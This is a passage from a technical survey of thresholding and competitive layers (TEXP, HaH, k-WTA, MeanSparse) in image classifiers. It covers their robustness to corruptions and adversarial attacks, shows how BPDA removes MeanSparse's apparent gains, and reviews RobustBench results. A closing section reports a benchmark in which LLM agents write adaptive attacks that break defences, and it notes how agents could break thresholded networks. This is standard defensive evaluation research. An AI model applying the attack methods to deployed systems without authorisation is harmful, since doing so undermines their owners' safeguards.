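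FAB or Square Attack succeeded on about 7% of the test images after both APGD attacks had failed. If these successes came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, they are a standard sign of gradient masking. The adversarially trained networks without TEXP scored 72.2% and 72.3% in the two papers, so the additional attacks apparently made little difference to them. The older layer with ordinary training scored 27.6% both times, so it does not show this sign. For the newer layer, Puranik and colleagues give only the combined result of the four attacks.

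The workshop paper also has the only test with several TEXP layers. Six of them raised a ResNet-20's ℓ∞ accuracy under the two APGD attacks from 0.2% to 21.6%. Adding the six layers to an adversarially trained ResNet-20 lowered this accuracy from 69.5% to 62.1%, a loss similar to the one on VGG-16.

### Corruptions and larger datasets

Common corruptions are the main target of the 2024 paper. The two columns on the right average over 19 kinds of corruption, and the accuracies are in per cent:

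| Dataset and network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Corruptions, all severities | Corruptions, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.3 | 24.8 | 72.3 | 54.7 |
| with TEXP | 88.3 | 75.1 | 80.4 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 51.3 | 34.8 |
| with TEXP | 78.4 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.5 | 55.6 | 38.3 | 17.9 |
| with TEXP | 72.0 | 62.6 | 41.8 | 21.0 |

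On CIFAR-10, TEXP slightly outperforms adversarial training, which averages 79.4% over all severities and 70.6% at the highest. The gains are smaller on the larger datasets. On ImageNet, TEXP raises accuracy by 3.5 points on corrupted images and lowers it by 3.5 on clean ones. Puranik and colleagues report no attacks on the CIFAR-100 or ImageNet networks.

The ImageNet network also needed different settings. Its inference tilt is 0.656, about eight times what the $1/\sqrt D$ rule gives. The paper prints the same number for the training tilt but describes it as ten times larger, so the training tilt is probably 6.56. On CIFAR-10, Puranik and colleagues varied the tilts and the weight of the objective over wide ranges, and every version had a better trade-off between clean and corrupted accuracy than HaH. They didn't repeat that study with attacks.

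TEXP scored 66.0% on severely low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, compared with 19.9% for the standard network and 76.0% for HaH. HaH is exactly invariant to the scale of its input, while TEXP is approximately invariant because of its threshold. Lowering an image's contrast brings each channel's softmax outputs closer together, but the threshold moves with their mean and standard deviation, so mostly the same locations pass it. TEXP did worst on fog, scoring 51.8%, compared with 63.8% for the standard network and 62.8% for HaH.

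Data augmentation works well alongside TEXP against image corruptions. With AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, TEXP averaged 78.3% accuracy at the highest corruption severity, compared with 74.0% for AugMix alone. Augmentation does little against adversarial attacks. AugMix raised TEXP's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by one point, and AutoAugment, a similar method, lowered it by 6.5 points.

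### After 2024

No group appears to have published an adaptive attack on TEXP, so its 41.5%, like HaH's 20.0%, was measured only with AutoAttack. The designers planned to train networks with several TEXP layers and to explore the layer's similarity to the attention step in transformers, which also matches inputs against templates and applies a softmax. Puranik was still presenting the method in a December 2024 talk at UC Santa Barbara, but no direct successor seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

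*Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares Hebbian networks trained with softmax competition to ones trained with a hard rule that keeps only the strongest channel at each location.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses a fixed rule based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. For each unit, the rule averages the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. It boosts a low output if that average is near 5/8 and keeps a high output high if the average is near 3/8. Training can't change the rule, whereas TEXP's competition depends on learned filters. Cohen and Gilmore report much better accuracy under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. TEXP comes within four points of adversarial training under Gaussian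 noise but is far behind it under the ℓ∞ attack.

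## Thresholding inside adversarially trained networks, 2024 to 2026

With ordinary training, the HaH and TEXP networks were both far less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than adversarially trained networks. When competition was built in before adversarial training, k-WTA had almost no robustness, and TEXP had less ℓ∞ robustness than the same network without TEXP. In 2024 Amini and colleagues introduced MeanSparse, which instead adds a thresholding step to networks that have already finished adversarial training and leaves their weights unchanged. Because the thresholds are added after training, they can't weaken the attack that adversarial training depends on.

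### Replacing values near the mean

MeanSparse sits in series with a network's activation functions. For each channel $c$, the designer runs the training set through the finished network and records the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the activations. From then on, the network turns an activation $a$ in that channel into

$$u=\begin{cases}\mu_c & \text{if } |a-\mu_c|\le\alpha\,\sigma_c\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

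The setting $\alpha$ controls the width of the blocked range, and $\alpha=0$ leaves the network as it was.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and $\alpha=0.25$. The blocked range is then 0.35 to 0.45, and every activation inside it becomes 0.40. If an attacker moves an activation from 0.42 to 0.44, the output stays at 0.40. Moving an activation from 0.44 to 0.46 changes the output from 0.40 to 0.46, three times the change in the activation. Moving one from 0.90 to 0.92 changes the output by the same 0.02.

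The reasoning resembles the older argument for sparse activations, but applies to activations near their mean instead of weak ones. An activation close to its usual value gives the later layers little information about the particular image, so replacing it should hinder the classifier less than the attacker.

### The objective behind the rule

The same rule follows from an objective that charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every activation that differs from its channel's mean:

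$$\min_u\;\tfrac12(u-a)^2+\lambda\,[u\ne\mu_c]$$

The bracket is 1 if $u$ differs from the mean and 0 if it doesn't. Only two values of $u$ can be best. Keeping $u=a$ costs $\lambda$, and moving to $u=\mu_c$ costs $\tfrac12(a-\mu_c)^2$. Any other value pays the fixed price and an error on top. The mean is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

$$|a-\mu_c|\le\sqrt{2\lambda}$$

and setting $\sqrt{2\lambda}=\alpha\sigma_c$ gives the MeanSparse rule. In the example, $\lambda=0.05^2/2=0.00125$. Replacing an activation of 0.44 costs 0.0008, so the rule replaces it. Replacing 0.47 would cost 0.00245, so 0.47 stays. Because the price depends on $\sigma_c$, a channel that varies a lot has a wider blocked range than a channel that barely varies.

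This is close to the sparse-coding objective of Olshausen and Field, except that it measures activity from the mean instead of from zero, and counts the departures instead of adding up their sizes. Unlike their penalty $|a|$, a count leaves the surviving activations unchanged, which suits a network whose later layers expect the original values. However, it also makes the output jump at the threshold.

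Training could include such a penalty in the loss. Gradient descent can't reduce a count directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training would have to alternate between updating the weights and applying the replacement rule. MeanSparse applies only the replacement rule, after training is complete.

### How it differs from a threshold at zero

HaH and TEXP set weak activations to zero and compute a new threshold for every image. Take six activations from the example channel, and compare MeanSparse with a rule that keeps the top third of the channel in the current image:

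| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| After MeanSparse | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| After keeping the top third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

MeanSparse keeps the weakest activation, 0.05, because it is unusually low for this channel and so may be informative. It changes the six values by 0.09 in total, while the other rule changes them by 1.28. Because its changes are small, MeanSparse can be added to a network that is already trained, whereas HaH and TEXP networks have to be trained with the thresholds in place.

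MeanSparse also involves no competition. A unit's output depends only on its own activation and on constants from the training set, so a strong activation elsewhere can't suppress it. In k-WTA, an attacker can switch a unit off by raising the activation of a competing unit. However, MeanSparse lacks HaH's insensitivity to contrast because the blocked range doesn't adapt to the image.

It makes deviations from the mean sparse, but the activations aren't sparse in the usual sense because most of them aren't zero.

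### The gains under AutoAttack

Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to some of the most robust networks available. The accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Budget | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 2.11 |
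| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.56 | 62.12 | 2.56 |

According to RobustBench, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60% on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ setting and from 75.22% to 75.13% on CIFAR-100. HaH had lowered it by more than five points.

These gains are smaller than those of the earlier defences, but they start from a much higher baseline, and a point and a half is a real advance at the top of a leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 157 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. The problem is that activations inside the blocked range have a gradient of exactly zero, and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD that rely on that gradient.

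### A better gradient removes the gain

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For MeanSparse the obvious substitute on the backward pass is the identity, as if the operator weren't there. RobustBench now lists lower figures for the MeanSparse networks, which come from AutoAttack's two PGD variants (APGD) combined with BPDA. In per cent:

| Base network | Base network alone | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
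|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

(The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth in layers and how many times wider it is than the basic design.)

In all three cases the stronger attack removes the whole gain and leaves robust accuracy slightly below the base network's. The ℓ2 gain seems to have disappeared too. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and its ℓ2 list for CIFAR-10 puts MeanSparse second, behind its own base network at 84.97%. The ImageNet gain comes from the same kind of test on the same kind of flat range, so it deserves little trust without a BPDA result.

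It's less clear that MeanSparse does harm. The base networks' AutoAttack figures are also upper bounds, but they are probably close to the true robust accuracy because these networks have no flat range to mislead an attacker. Two of the three gaps are about half a point, while the 2.1-point gap for the RaWideResNet is stronger evidence of harm. Nothing in these results suggests that MeanSparse makes a network more robust.

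RobustBench records an earlier case with the same pattern. In 2021 Kang and colleagues attached a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network, which raised its score under AutoAttack from 66.58% to 71.28%. Transferring perturbations made for the original network to the combination reduced its score to 64.20%. When a defender adds a step to a finished network, an attacker can use the original network as an excellent substitute model.

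Some such additions remain robust under adapted attacks. MixedNUTS, which combines the predictions of an accurate network and a robust one, had its robust accuracy fall from 70.08% to 69.71% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to it.

### Why the perturbation still gets through

A short calculation suggests why the identity works so well as a substitute. Suppose a channel's activations are normally distributed and an attacker raises them all by 1% of a standard deviation, which is 0.002 in the example channel.

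With $\alpha=0.25$, about 80% of the activations lie outside the blocked range and pass the shift on in full, which contributes 0.0016 to the average change in output. Most of the others do not change. About 0.8% of all activations cross into or out of the range, and each of those jumps by about 0.05, which together adds another 0.0004. The average output therefore moves by 0.0020, almost exactly as much as the input did.

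The gradient registers the 80% and misses the jumps. For a normal distribution and a small shift, the average change in output per unit of shift is one minus the share of the channel's variance that the operator removes:

| $\alpha$ | Activations replaced by the mean | Variance removed | Average slope in the gradient | Actual average change per unit of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.03% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
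| 0.25 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.80 |

A narrow range removes very little of either the signal or the perturbation, so it hardly affects clean accuracy or an attack. A wide range would block more of the perturbation but would also discard much of the signal. For small $\alpha$, the identity's constant slope of 1 describes the operator's average behaviour better than the operator's true gradient does.

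Activations in real channels aren't normally distributed, and an attacker doesn't shift them all equally, but the calculation still fits the size of the effect. Most of the gradient survives, so plain AutoAttack still finds most of the adversarial examples and overestimates robust accuracy by only two or three points. Ordinary gradient attacks overestimated robust accuracy by about fifty points in an adversarially trained k-WTA network, where 90% of activations are zero and the winners keep changing.

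### Where the leaderboard stands

In April 2026, the top RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks dated from 2023 and 2024. The leader was the WideResNet-94-16 that MeanSparse started from, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the leader was a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, whose designers used 50 million synthetic images. The leaderboard depends on submissions, so it may be missing newer work.

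MeanSparse is the only entry near the top of either list whose description mentions thresholding or competition. The main source of progress has been training data. Several groups have adversarially trained a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, which makes the effect fairly easy to see. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Year | Extra training images | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
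| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The training recipes changed too, so the data may not account for all of the 13.5-point gain. Clean accuracy rose by eight points over the same period, whereas almost every competitive layer has lowered it. Changing the architecture has produced a much smaller gain. The RaWideResNet, a redesign of the same network for robustness that is also trained on 50 million synthetic images, reaches 71.07%, a gain of 0.4 points.

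Scale has had a similar effect on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes adversarial training on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion web images. The resulting ViT-g, a plain vision transformer, beat the earlier AutoAttack records by 11.4 points for ℓ∞, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. If the earlier ℓ∞ record was the 59.56% that MeanSparse started from, the new result would be about 71%, compared with the 62.12% that MeanSparse reached under AutoAttack.

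The softmax in a transformer's attention step is a kind of competition, and TEXP's designers had likened it to their own layer. But a transformer has this step with or without adversarial training, so the softmax can't explain a gain that came from more training.

The older competitive designs barely feature. k-WTA is 94th of the 99 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 7.40% after one run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. HaH and TEXP aren't on the list. Some other designs couldn't join it, because Croce and colleagues accept only defences that

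- generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input;
- use no randomness when they classify an image;
- run no optimisation loop.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The second rule excludes stochastic activation pruning and networks that draw their winners at random. The third excludes the locally competitive algorithm, which iterates towards a sparse code. MeanSparse passes because its gradient vanishes only inside the blocked range, and HaH and TEXP would probably pass too. Although MeanSparse satisfies all three rules, AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by a couple of points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries. Croce and colleagues allow for such errors by inviting outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

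### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take experts time to develop, and few researchers want to spend that time on a defence that isn't widely used. Yao and colleagues' search program automated part of this work, and the agents that Carlini and colleagues tested write the whole attack. The benchmark for these agents includes k-WTA and stochastic activation pruning, but not HaH, TEXP or MeanSparse.

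The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and works through four tasks.

1. Write a function that runs the defence on an image and returns the class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it yields a gradient.
3. Take a single fast-gradient-sign step, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend the single step to a full iterative attack.

In tests from March 2025, the best single agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first task for 31 of 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken when accuracy falls below half its value on clean images.

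k-WTA was one of the easier targets. At a budget of 8/255, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o reduced it to 8.1%, 9.5% and 10.0%. Oddly, when a second model, o3-mini, gave advice to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the accuracy left was 58.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues published their attack on k-WTA in 2020, so the models' training data may have included it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because giving an agent the published attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate. They also warn against treating any single result as a definitive break, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

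A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The best agent left Ensemble Everything Everywhere with 83.7% accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues, attacking by hand, had reduced it to 11.3%. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix for defences with misleading gradients.

That weakness matters particularly for thresholded networks. HaH, TEXP and MeanSparse all return a gradient without an error message, so an agent could mark the second task complete and continue with a gradient that ignores every blocked activation. MeanSparse blocks perhaps a fifth of activations at $\alpha=0.25$, while HaH blocks four-fifths of each channel in six layers. An agent would only need to be told to use BPDA on the threshold. Cost is no obstacle, since the 2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and agents have improved a great deal since.
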